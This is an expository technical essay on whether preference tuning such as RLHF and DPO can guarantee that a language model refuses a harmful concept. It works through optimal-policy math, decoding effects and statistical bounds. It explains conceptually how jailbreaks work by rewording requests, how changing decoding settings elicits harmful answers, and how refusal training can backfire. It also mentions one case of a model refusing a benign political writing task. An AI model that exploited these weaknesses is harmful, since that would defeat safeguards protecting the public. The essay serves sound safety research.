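# Can preference tuning guarantee that a language model refuses a harmful concept?

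## What would a guarantee of refusal say?

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers then adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. When a prompt asks for something dangerous, such as instructions for a weapon, the preferred answer is a refusal, so tuning also teaches the model to refuse some requests. This works on most requests, but people who look for failures keep finding them. Those failures have led to interest in a formal guarantee, a proof that the model will refuse a harmful request however anyone words it. Before asking whether such a proof is possible, we have to decide exactly what it should prove, and the possible definitions of refusing a harmful request differ a good deal.

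### How a model learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given any text, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them, as the one to come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write it, in slightly different symbols, as

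$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer of $L$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer that precedes token $t$. So a prompt does not settle what the model will answer. It settles a distribution over all possible answers, and there are a great many: with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, answers 100 tokens long number about $10^{470}$. Nearly all of them are gibberish with negligible probability. Among the rest are refusals, helpful answers, and possibly the very answers the developer hoped to prevent.

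The distribution first takes shape in pretraining, when developers train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not yet answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model that received the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with rambling web-style text about senators, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers, called demonstrations, and learns the question-and-answer format.

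Preference tuning asks less of its human teachers. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, points out that a rater who could not write the ideal reply can often say which of two replies is safer or more helpful. In the classic form of the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second network, the reward model, to these verdicts. It gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$, and the gap between two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer the one answer to the other; equal scores mean an even chance. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, less a charge for straying. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey of such methods, has the objective in this form:

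$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that departure. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement and is unreliable on answers far from those that people compared. Without it, as Zhao explains, training can settle on a narrow set of answers that score highly because of the reward model's mistakes.

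Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains directly on the comparisons, raising the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to the odds under the reference model. This is possible because the objective above has a known best solution, which is the reference model's distribution with its probabilities reweighted by reward.

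Both methods judge whole answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning works token by token. Lambert counts preference tuning as one of three kinds of post-training in current use, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference tuning provides a limited signal for guaranteeing refusal, because each comparison records only that one answer to one prompt was better than another. It doesn't prohibit any answer, and it doesn't cover any other prompt.

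### Queries and concepts

A refusal here means an answer that withholds the harmful information requested, with or without an apology. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to supply such information despite its training. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test for jailbreaks, which is to give the model a collection of attack prompts and report the attack success rate, the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer.

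Jailbreaks typically change how a request is worded or framed but not what it asks for. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) built a theory on this observation in *Mission Impossible*. They split every prompt into a concept, which is the information it seeks, and a query, which is the wording and framing around the concept. For example, "tutorial on making a cake" is a concept, and "Tell me how to" is the beginning of a query that can go with it. Some pairings make no sense, such as a "who is" query with the cake tutorial, so they count only plausible prompts.

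The split holds the concept fixed and leaves the query free, which defines the attacker's range in text roughly as a distance does for images. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers limit how far the attacker may move the pixels, normally so little that a person would not see the difference. In text, a reader can see every change. The attacker's range is also not small, since two requests for the same thing may have no words in common.

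The set of plausible prompts is enormous. Su and colleagues include many prompts that appear in no training corpus, such as ordinary questions followed by stray characters, because people can still understand them. Other languages, fictional settings and earlier turns of a conversation multiply the possibilities. A developer who has tested ten thousand wordings of a request knows how the model behaves on those, but an attacker can use a different one. A guarantee about the concept therefore has to cover wordings that nobody has tested or even thought of. Testing alone can't provide that, so the guarantee needs an argument that extends from the prompts someone has examined to the rest.

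### What the guarantee ranges over

Write $E_h(c)$ for the set of harmful answers about a concept $c$. For a given query $q$, the residual harmful probability is the total probability of that set:

$$H(q,c) = \sum_{y \in E_h(c)} \pi(y \mid q, c).$$

A single refusal reveals little about the total probability of harmful answers. In an illustration by Kapoor and colleagues, the model refuses under greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token), so a one-shot test would mark the prompt as safe. But harmful answers hold 28% of the probability, so anyone who samples repeatedly will get one before long.

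The promise that a developer would most like to make about $H$ is a uniform guarantee:

$$H(q,c) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } q \in \mathcal{Q}_c,$$

where $\mathcal{Q}_c$ is the set of plausible queries for the concept and $\varepsilon$ is a limit fixed in advance. A model that answers every prompt on every subject with an apology satisfies it with $\varepsilon = 0$, so the question only has a point for models that remain useful on other matters.

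The guarantee is hard to establish mainly because it must hold for every prompt. Bounds on $H$ for a single prompt, or on its average over many prompts, are much easier to establish but much weaker. Nazeri and colleagues study the single-prompt problem. An average requires a stated distribution of prompts, such as the traffic a chatbot receives or the contents of a benchmark. Nazeri and colleagues keep the two kinds of bound separate because the average combines two sources of chance, which prompt arrives and which answer the model then samples.

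Suppose a model always complies with one wording of a harmful request and refuses every other, and that this wording makes up one in ten thousand of the harmful requests it receives. The model refuses 99.99% of those requests, so the average of $H$ is 0.0001, but its maximum is 1. A test on 300 requests from the same traffic would have about a 97% chance of missing the wording and giving the model a perfect score. Anyone who finds the wording can use it every time and tell others. If the wording never occurs in ordinary traffic, the average is exactly zero, but the maximum is still 1.

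Published safety figures are averages of this kind. In results Anthropic released in July 2026, its model Claude Opus 5 declined all 300 harmful requests in a single-turn test on election integrity. In a second test, simulated users pushed for prohibited goals over several turns, and the model responded appropriately in 91% of 120 conversations. The two tests contain different requests, so the gap does not cleanly measure the effect of framing, but nobody could have predicted the second figure from the first.

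Searching for bad prompts can refute a uniform guarantee by finding a high harmful probability, but it can't prove one. Kapoor and colleagues track the largest harmful probability among all the prompts an attacker has tried within a budget. Even with an exact value of $H$ at each prompt, that figure is only a lower bound on the true maximum, since an untried prompt might do worse. A low figure could therefore mean either that the guarantee holds or that the search was unlucky.

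The worth of a guarantee also depends on the number of samples and the decoding settings. If $H$ is one in a thousand for some prompt, a user who tries it once will almost certainly get a refusal, but one who tries it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of at least one harmful answer. Su and colleagues account for repeated attempts by saying that a prompt jailbreaks the model if its total harmful probability reaches a small threshold $p$. At that threshold, an attacker needs about $1/p$ attempts on average. Su and colleagues also hold the decoding settings fixed, as a guarantee must, because changing how the software samples tokens changes the distribution it samples from.

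A guarantee can also apply either to a particular model or to the training method that produces it. Su and colleagues treat the outcome of training as a random draw from a distribution over possible models, and their main result holds with a certain probability over that draw. A claim that 99 training runs in 100 yield a safe model describes the training method, so it doesn't establish whether the one model a developer releases is safe. Likewise, a proof that most runs yield a breakable model leaves open the possibility that a particular model can't be broken.

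### Zero and very small

If a guarantee of refusal means that harmful answers have zero probability, preference tuning usually can't provide one. Neural language models usually give every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, as Zhao notes, so every possible answer, including the harmful ones, has some probability too. Nazeri and colleagues likewise observe that the chance of a harmful answer is rarely exactly zero, however well developers train the model.

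A limit on the probability of a harmful answer can be above zero and still guarantee refusal for any practical purpose. Suppose someone proved that $H(q,c)$ is at most $10^{-30}$ for every query. A service that answered ten million requests a second for a century would handle about $3 \times 10^{16}$ requests. Even if every request were an attack, the expected number of harmful answers would be at most about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. Adapting to each refusal wouldn't help the attacker, because the limit holds for every prompt (provided that $\mathcal{Q}_c$ includes prompts with a conversation already in them). An argument against uniform guarantees therefore has to show that some wording raises the probability above any useful limit, not just that some harmful probability remains after training.

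How small a limit must be to be useful depends on the traffic and the harm. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a deployer who handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. That is one in roughly 315 million requests, and the paper recommends certifying a limit of about $10^{-9}$. Its certificates set the same limit for every prompt, as a guarantee against attackers must. An atomic certificate limits the probability of one particular answer, and a domain certificate applies the same limit to each answer in a forbidden set.

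The certificate limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately, which does not limit their total probability. Refusal of a concept depends on the total, because any phrasing of the harmful content would serve an attacker. If the same dangerous instructions could appear in a million different phrasings, each with a probability of up to $10^{-9}$, the certificate would permit a total probability of one in a thousand, and long answers have far more than a million phrasings. Emde and colleagues say that one could in principle add up the separate limits, but that the sum is out of reach because the forbidden set grows exponentially with the length of the answers and nobody can describe it precisely. In practice, they certify against a finite sample of forbidden answers.

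### The rule that defines harm

The proof takes the set $E_h(c)$ as given, so it covers only the answers that some rule has classified as harmful. Nazeri and colleagues call this rule a safety oracle and allow it to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Their one condition is that an answer which has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows, so a disclaimer at the end doesn't make an answer with a harmful recipe in the middle safe. The proof doesn't otherwise depend on the quality of the rule. If a classifier misses harmful instructions in an unusual format, a bound computed with that classifier is still correct but gives no protection against those instructions. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which presents a method for steering a model's internal states away from unsafe text, disclaims any worst-case guarantee partly because it would need a perfect classifier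 for all possible prompts and answers, and the data for training classifiers are finite.

A perfect classifier would also require people to agree on what counts as harmful, which is not a technical problem. Su and colleagues concede that the answer varies with culture, law and social norms. Zhao adds that the raters behind preference data disagree among themselves, and that a majority verdict can hide serious harm to a minority. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 sometimes gave harm-reduction advice in conversations about self-harm. Some might consider this prudent, but Anthropic counts it as a fault because clinicians contest the practice. In another case, the model declined to write reactions to a political debate in the voices of invented people, because the result could serve as a template for fake grassroots campaigning. The same lines would usually be acceptable in a novel. A rule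 based only on the text of the answer cannot distinguish the two uses, and a rule that also considers the prompt depends on what the user chooses to reveal.

The difficulty varies by concept. Reasonable people disagree much more about whether political satire or security research is harmful than about whether working instructions for a nerve agent are. A guarantee of refusal makes most sense for concepts like nerve agent instructions, where the set of harmful answers is far too large to list but most judges would draw its boundary in about the same place.

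## Why does preference tuning leave harmful answers possible?

In the exact solution to the preference-tuning objective, every answer that was possible before tuning remains possible afterwards. If the model could give instructions for a nerve agent before tuning, this holds for those instructions too, even when raters nearly always prefer a refusal. The solution also gives the remaining probability, which can be extremely small for a single prompt.

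### The best solution for one prompt

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation, so that $\pi(y)$ is the tuned model's probability for answer $y$ and $r(y)$ is the answer's reward. The objective is then the average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, derive the best $\pi$ in a few lines. Put both terms under one sum and take out a factor of $-\beta$. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

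$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator gives each answer a positive weight, but the weights need not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns them into a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

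$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Training cannot change $Z$, which depends only on the reference model, the rewards and $\beta$. The KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The tuned probability of an answer is then its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z$.

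The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so the probability of a harmful answer can reach zero only if the reference model already gave it zero probability, if its reward is minus infinity, or in the limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. Even that limit does not guarantee safety because, as Zhao notes, the distribution then concentrates on the answers with the highest reward. If the reward model mistakenly assigns the highest reward to a harmful answer, the tuned model will produce that answer every time.

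Zhao proves the same result with a Lagrange multiplier, which makes it clearer why the solution gives no answer zero probability. Apart from a constant that is the same for all answers, the gain from slightly raising the probability of $y$ is $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$. This grows without limit as $\pi(y)$ approaches zero, so moving a small enough amount of probability onto an answer that has none raises the objective, however bad the answer is.

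### How much harm remains

The amount by which it raises the objective can be tiny. Suppose that before tuning a model answers some prompt harmfully with probability 0.9 and refuses with probability 0.1. Every refusal earns 2 more units of reward than any harmful answer, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The total $Z$ cancels when we take the ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{harm})}{\pi^*(\text{refusal})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times e^{-2/0.1} = 9\, e^{-20} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{-8}.$$

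The odds of a harmful answer fall from 9:1 to about one in 54 million. A model that always refused would score only about two billionths of a unit lower on the objective. No training run could detect that difference, so the derivation's proof that the probability can't be exactly zero has no practical importance for this prompt. Su and colleagues say the KL penalty keeps harmful answers in the model's support (the answers with probability above zero), but they add in a footnote that training can still push the probability of those answers close to zero.

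The Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of preference data, converts the gap $\Delta$ between two rewards into a rate of preference:

$$P(\text{refusal preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}.$$

In the example, a reward gap of 2 means that raters prefer the refusal in 88% of comparisons, which is odds of $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1. Tuning divides the reference model's odds of a harmful answer by the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so refusal becomes nearly certain even though raters prefer the harmful answer in about one comparison in eight.

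The following table shows the harmful probability at the optimum for other majorities and other values of $\beta$, again starting from 0.9.

| Comparisons favouring refusal | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 86% | 80% | 14% |
| 88% | 55% | 14% | $1.9 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 99% | 8% | 0.09% | $1.0 \times 10^{-19}$ |

When raters split evenly, tuning changes nothing, whatever the value of $\beta$. A narrow majority for refusal, which might occur on a contested request, leaves a substantial probability of a harmful answer even at $\beta = 0.1$. But when raters agree strongly, the optimum can meet a very strict limit. Reducing the harmful probability on this prompt to $10^{-30}$ with $\beta = 0.1$ would require a reward gap of about 7.1, which corresponds to 99.92% of comparisons favouring refusal.

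These figures assume that all harmful answers have the same reward. A real reward model makes errors, and the exponential magnifies them. Suppose it scores some harmful answers as highly as a refusal, perhaps because they open with a warning, and that these answers make up one thousandth of the original harmful probability. Tuning doesn't change the ratio of their probability to that of refusal, which stays at 0.0009 to 0.1. The total harmful probability is then almost 1%, nearly half a million times what it was without the error. The remaining harmful probability therefore depends more on the few answers that the reward model scores too highly than on the typical harmful answer.

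### The same target without a reward model

DPO aims at the same distribution. Rafailov and colleagues take the logarithm of the solution above and solve it for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z$, which nobody could compute for all possible answers, drops out. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, and let $m$ be the change in their log-odds since the start of tuning:

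$$m = \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

The gap in reward is then $\beta m$. DPO makes the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$ over the comparisons, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. If 88% of comparisons prefer the refusal, the best fit has $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.88$, so $\beta m = 2$ and $m = 20$. The odds of harm fall by a factor of $e^{20}$, as before.

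The match requires raters to behave as the Bradley–Terry model describes, and the theorem in Rafailov and colleagues also requires a reference model that gives every answer a probability above zero. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss controls only the ratio between the probabilities of two compared answers, not the probability of each. The loss therefore does not determine which answers gain the probability taken from a rejected one.

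### When the raters are unanimous

In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of the raters' odds of preferring refusal. It is 4.6 when 99% of comparisons favour refusal, 6.9 at 99.9%, and infinite at 100%. Unless the data are unanimous or $\beta$ approaches zero, therefore, tuning cannot remove an answer that the reference model allowed.

Unanimity is also common in preference data. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that datasets often hold only one comparison for each prompt. A single comparison is always unanimous, so the best fit has an infinite gap and gives the rejected answer zero probability relative to the preferred one, whatever the value of $\beta$. This problem is most closely associated with *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues. According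 to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, they claim that DPO overfits the data and effectively ignores the KL penalty when preferences are unanimous or nearly unanimous.

No finite training run reduces the probability of a harmful answer to zero this way. The loss on a single pair keeps falling as $m$ grows and never reaches a minimum, but the size of each update is proportional to $1 - \sigma(\beta m)$, which shrinks. With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is 0.12 when $m$ is 20 and about 0.00005 when $m$ is 100. Removing the weighting isn't a simple fix, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without it could make the model degenerate.

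The infinite gap also applies only to the rejected text in the comparison, not to other harmful answers to the same prompt that appear in no comparison. A unanimous sample is weak evidence that everyone agrees. If 97% of raters preferred the refusal, all 100 comparisons in a sample would still favour it about 5% of the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a remedy for the overfitting. They replace the reward with a function of the preference rate, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that RLHF and DPO are special cases of this more general objective. The function that gives DPO's optimum is the log-odds, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, explains, and the log-odds are infinite at a rate of 100%. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the preference rate itself, which cannot exceed 1. For a recorded comparison,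 its loss is

$$\left( m - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2,$$

so training aims for a fixed change in the log-odds instead of an ever larger one. The survey reports a synthetic experiment, on a toy choice problem rather than a language task, in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

Because the target is fixed, a rejected answer also keeps a definite share of the probability. Suppose the model in the earlier example had only one harmful answer and one refusal. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is $m = 5$, and the odds of harm fall from 9 to 0.06. The harmful answer still has a probability of nearly 6%, even though the raters were unanimous. This probability can be made very small, since with $\beta = 0.01$ the odds would be about $2 \times 10^{-21}$. But if $\beta$ were above about 0.23, the harmful answer would remain the more likely of the two at zero loss. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not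 Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves more generally that a perfect fit still ranks the rejected answer first if the reference model favours it by more than the target margin.

### Non-zero probability without the penalty

If a developer dropped the KL penalty altogether, harmful answers would still have some probability because of the way a language model produces its output. At each step the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

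$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

As long as the scores are finite, every token probability $p_i$ is above zero (apart from rounding in the computer), and so is the probability of every answer. Training can lower a token's score by any finite amount without making the token impossible.

The minimum probability that softmax imposes is far too small to be a practical concern. If the highest and lowest scores differ by 30 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the probability of a token cannot fall below about $2 \times 10^{-18}$. Any string of 100 tokens, including gibberish, therefore has a probability of at least about $10^{-1773}$.

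The KL penalty can keep the remaining harmful answers competent, which makes them more useful to an attacker. At its optimum, the tuned model multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that depends only on reward, so two answers with the same reward keep their relative odds. Suppose the reference model was a hundred times more likely to give a correct set of harmful instructions than a garbled one, and the reward model gives both the same low reward. The tuned model will produce both less often, but it will still be a hundred times more likely to give the correct set.

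Softmax and the KL penalty each leave harmful answers possible, so removing only one is not enough. Even if the output layer could produce exact zeros, the optimum under the KL penalty would still give harmful answers some probability. Training without the penalty leaves softmax in place, and so does training with a safer reference distribution for harmful prompts, as in the E-RLHF objective of Su and colleagues.

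### Decoding can make an answer impossible

Softmax never gives a token zero probability, but the software that picks tokens can still exclude some. Greedy decoding discards every token but the most probable one. Top-k decoding keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p decoding keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen level $p$. Under any of these rules, an answer is impossible if even one of its tokens is discarded at its position. Temperature, another common setting, sharpens or flattens the probabilities but removes no tokens unless it is set to zero, which is equivalent to greedy decoding.

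A small change in a model's token probabilities can make a harmful answer possible where decoding had ruled it out. Suppose the most likely first token begins a refusal and has probability 0.96, while a token that begins a harmful answer has probability 0.03. Top-p decoding at 0.95 keeps only the refusal token, because it reaches the threshold by itself, so the harmful answer has probability zero. If rewording the request changes the two probabilities to 0.93 and 0.06, the refusal token no longer reaches 0.95 by itself, so decoding keeps both tokens. After rescaling, the token that begins the harmful answer has about a 6% chance of being chosen.

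With greedy decoding the jump is larger still, because each prompt has only one possible answer and the harmful probability is either 0 or 1. Guaranteeing refusal then means guaranteeing that no wording of the request ever makes a harmful continuation the most likely one at the points that matter. It isn't enough for refusals to be more likely in total. If refusals begin with three different tokens, each with probability 0.2, and harmful answers begin with a single token with probability 0.4, the model would refuse 60% of the time under ordinary sampling, but greedy decoding would pick the harmful opening every time.

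These zeros also come from the software's settings, not from the trained model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the settings fixed, but anyone who downloads the model's weights can choose others. Su and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 or earlier in which changing the decoding process was enough to get varied harmful answers from safety-trained models of the time, without disguising the request.

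### From one prompt to others

Training only approximates the solution $\pi^*$. Nobody can list all the answers to a prompt and compute their weights, so reinforcement learning improves the model from sampled answers. Once the harmful probability on a prompt falls to one in 10,000, a batch of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of containing no harmful ones. If every answer in the batch is a refusal with the same reward, the rewards provide no signal for lowering the harmful probability further. The trained model's harmful probability might therefore stay well above the example's optimum of 2 in 100 million, and the derivation doesn't establish by how much.

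The preference-tuning objective contains no term for prompts outside the training data. Rafailov and colleagues derive its solution as though developers could choose a separate distribution of responses for each prompt, and that solution holds only for prompts that the training distribution includes. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so its behaviour on an unfamiliar wording depends on how its training generalises.

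Even if training reached the optimum on every prompt, the probability of a harmful answer would vary with the wording, because the reference probabilities and the rewards both depend on the prompt. In the earlier example, the reference odds of harm were 9, $\beta$ was 0.1, and the reward model scored refusal 2 units higher than the harmful answer. If a fictional framing reduces that difference to 0.2 and leaves the reference odds unchanged, the odds of harm at the optimum are $9\,e^{-2}$, or about 1.2, and the tuned model gives the harmful answer more than half the time.

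## Does training on examples cover the whole concept?

Because a model uses the same weights for every prompt, an update that teaches it to refuse one request also changes its answers to others. Otherwise, developers would have to train on every wording separately. But many settings of the weights fit the same preference comparisons, and they can produce different answers to wordings missing from the dataset. Statistical learning theory bounds how much these differences can matter, provided that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts.

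### What a statistical bound covers

Suppose a developer draws $n$ prompts independently from some distribution and records how often a model fails by giving a harmful answer. Call that observed rate $\hat R(\pi)$ and the true rate over the whole distribution $R(\pi)$. If training selects the model from a finite set $\Pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model in the set satisfies

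$$R(\pi) \le \hat R(\pi) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Pi| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The term $\ln|\Pi|$ is there because the developer used the same prompts to choose the model, and among many candidates some will do well on those prompts by luck. This term makes the bound useless for large networks. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has $\ln|\Pi| \approx 9 \times 10^{10}$, so even a million prompts give a bound of over 200 on a failure rate that cannot exceed 1. Other bounds can be tighter, such as the PAC-Bayesian bound that Su and colleagues apply to pretraining. A developer can also avoid the term by testing the finished model on fresh prompts. If 3,000 of them produce no failure, the true failure rate is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

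That 0.1% is an average over all prompts. Take a concept $c$ that makes up 0.01% of them, and let $R_c$ be the failure rate on that concept. Since

$$R = 0.0001\,R_c + 0.9999\,R_{\text{other}},$$

a model that fails every time on $c$ adds only 0.01% to the average, a tenth of what the bound allows. It could fail completely on ten such concepts and still meet the bound. Put the other way round, the bound on $R_c$ is $0.001/0.0001 = 10$, which is no limit at all.

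To show from general traffic that $R_c$ is at most 1%, the developer would need to show that the overall failure rate is at most one in a million, which would take about 3 million test prompts without a failure. Testing the concept separately would take only about 300 prompts without a failure. But that result would still be an average over wordings, and an attacker can choose a rare wording.

Training data drawn from ordinary traffic would contain just as few prompts about $c$. A set of 10,000 comparisons would include one on average, and would have a 37% chance of including none. Developers can add harmful prompts on purpose, but only about concepts they have already thought of.

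### Answers that nobody compared

The data can also be thin in answers, and the inferred reward is least reliable for those that nobody compared. Theorists measure this lack of coverage with a concentrability coefficient. Let $\nu_0(x)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ and $\pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid x)$ the probability that answer $a$ enters the dataset for that prompt. For a model $\pi$, the coefficient is

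$$C(\pi) = \sum_x \nu_0(x) \sum_a \frac{\pi(a \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid x)}.$$

If half the answers to a single prompt in the data are the same refusal, a model that always gives that refusal has a coefficient of $1/0.5 = 2$. A model that always gives an answer with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the data has a coefficient of a million, and if the answer could never appear, the coefficient is infinite.

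Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that guarantees for plain DPO depend on the largest coefficient any model could have. The guarantees therefore require the data to have some chance of including practically every possible answer, even those no sensible model would give. This is because DPO treats its estimate of the reward as exact. If an answer that raters have hardly tested comes out slightly ahead of a well-tested one, DPO favours it.

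Their remedy, called PEPO, is pessimism. It splits the comparisons into separate subsets, trains a DPO-style model on each, and scores every answer by the lowest probability that any of them gives it, after an adjustment for each prompt. An answer therefore scores well only if all the models support it. For $N$ comparisons, and apart from logarithmic factors, Barla and colleagues prove with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

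$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi_{\text{out}}) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^\star)\, e^{R_{\max}}\, |\mathcal X|\, |\mathcal A|^2 \log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $J$ is the usual objective, reward minus the KL penalty, $\pi_{\text{out}}$ is the resulting model, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of prompts and answers. The comparison model $\pi^\star$ can be any model, including one that refuses every harmful request, and the data need to cover only the answers $\pi^\star$ gives.

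This is progress on coverage, but it doesn't guarantee refusal of a particular concept. $J$ averages over prompts drawn from $\nu_0$, so a concept that makes up 0.01% of prompts can lower the average reward by at most $0.0001\,R_{\max}$. A model could fail on all of those prompts and still meet any larger tolerance. The theorem also applies to the tabular setting, where prompts and answers form finite lists and the model can have a separate distribution for each prompt. Training such a model on one wording teaches it nothing about another. There are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token answers, so the factor $|\mathcal A|^2$ makes the bound numerically useless. The experiments are more encouraging, though they did not test refusal. On a benchmark of general instruction following, a practical version of PEPO beat the starting Llama model in 76% of comparisons, while two earlier pessimistic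 methods did so in about 70%.

### When both answers lose probability

Even on a prompt in the dataset, both compared answers can lose probability, because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between their probabilities. Suppose training lowers the probability of the preferred refusal from 0.6 to 0.3 and of the rejected answer from 0.3 to 0.003, while a harmful answer that nobody compared rises from 0.1 to 0.697. The odds of the refusal over the rejected answer rise from 2 to 100, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, even though the model is now more likely to give a harmful answer.

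*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) finds this weakness in margin-based methods generally, not only in DPO. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that the DPO loss is lowest when the rejected answer's probability is close to zero, regardless of the preferred answer's probability.

The DPO loss also follows from a second objective, which penalizes leaving the reference model only on the compared answers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach et al., 2026) proves that if some uncompared answer has a reward at least as high as those of the compared answers, the best solution to this objective cuts every compared answer to at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. This condition is easy to meet because nearly all possible answers are uncompared.

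In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect likelihood displacement and showed that the probability can move to an answer with the opposite meaning. They trained small models on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

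The explanation lies in the output layer, which stores a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$. Apart from an amount that is the same for all tokens, the log-probability of $z$ changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}} \rangle.$$

The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, and subtracting one from the other cancels what they share. The difference may have little to do with negation and can point towards "Yes".

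Razin and colleagues then tried ordinary refusal training on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. For each prompt in a benchmark of unsafe requests, the model wrote two answers, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. They trained with DPO on 85% of the prompts and held out the rest. Although the training did not aim to make the models more helpful, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on the held-out prompts.

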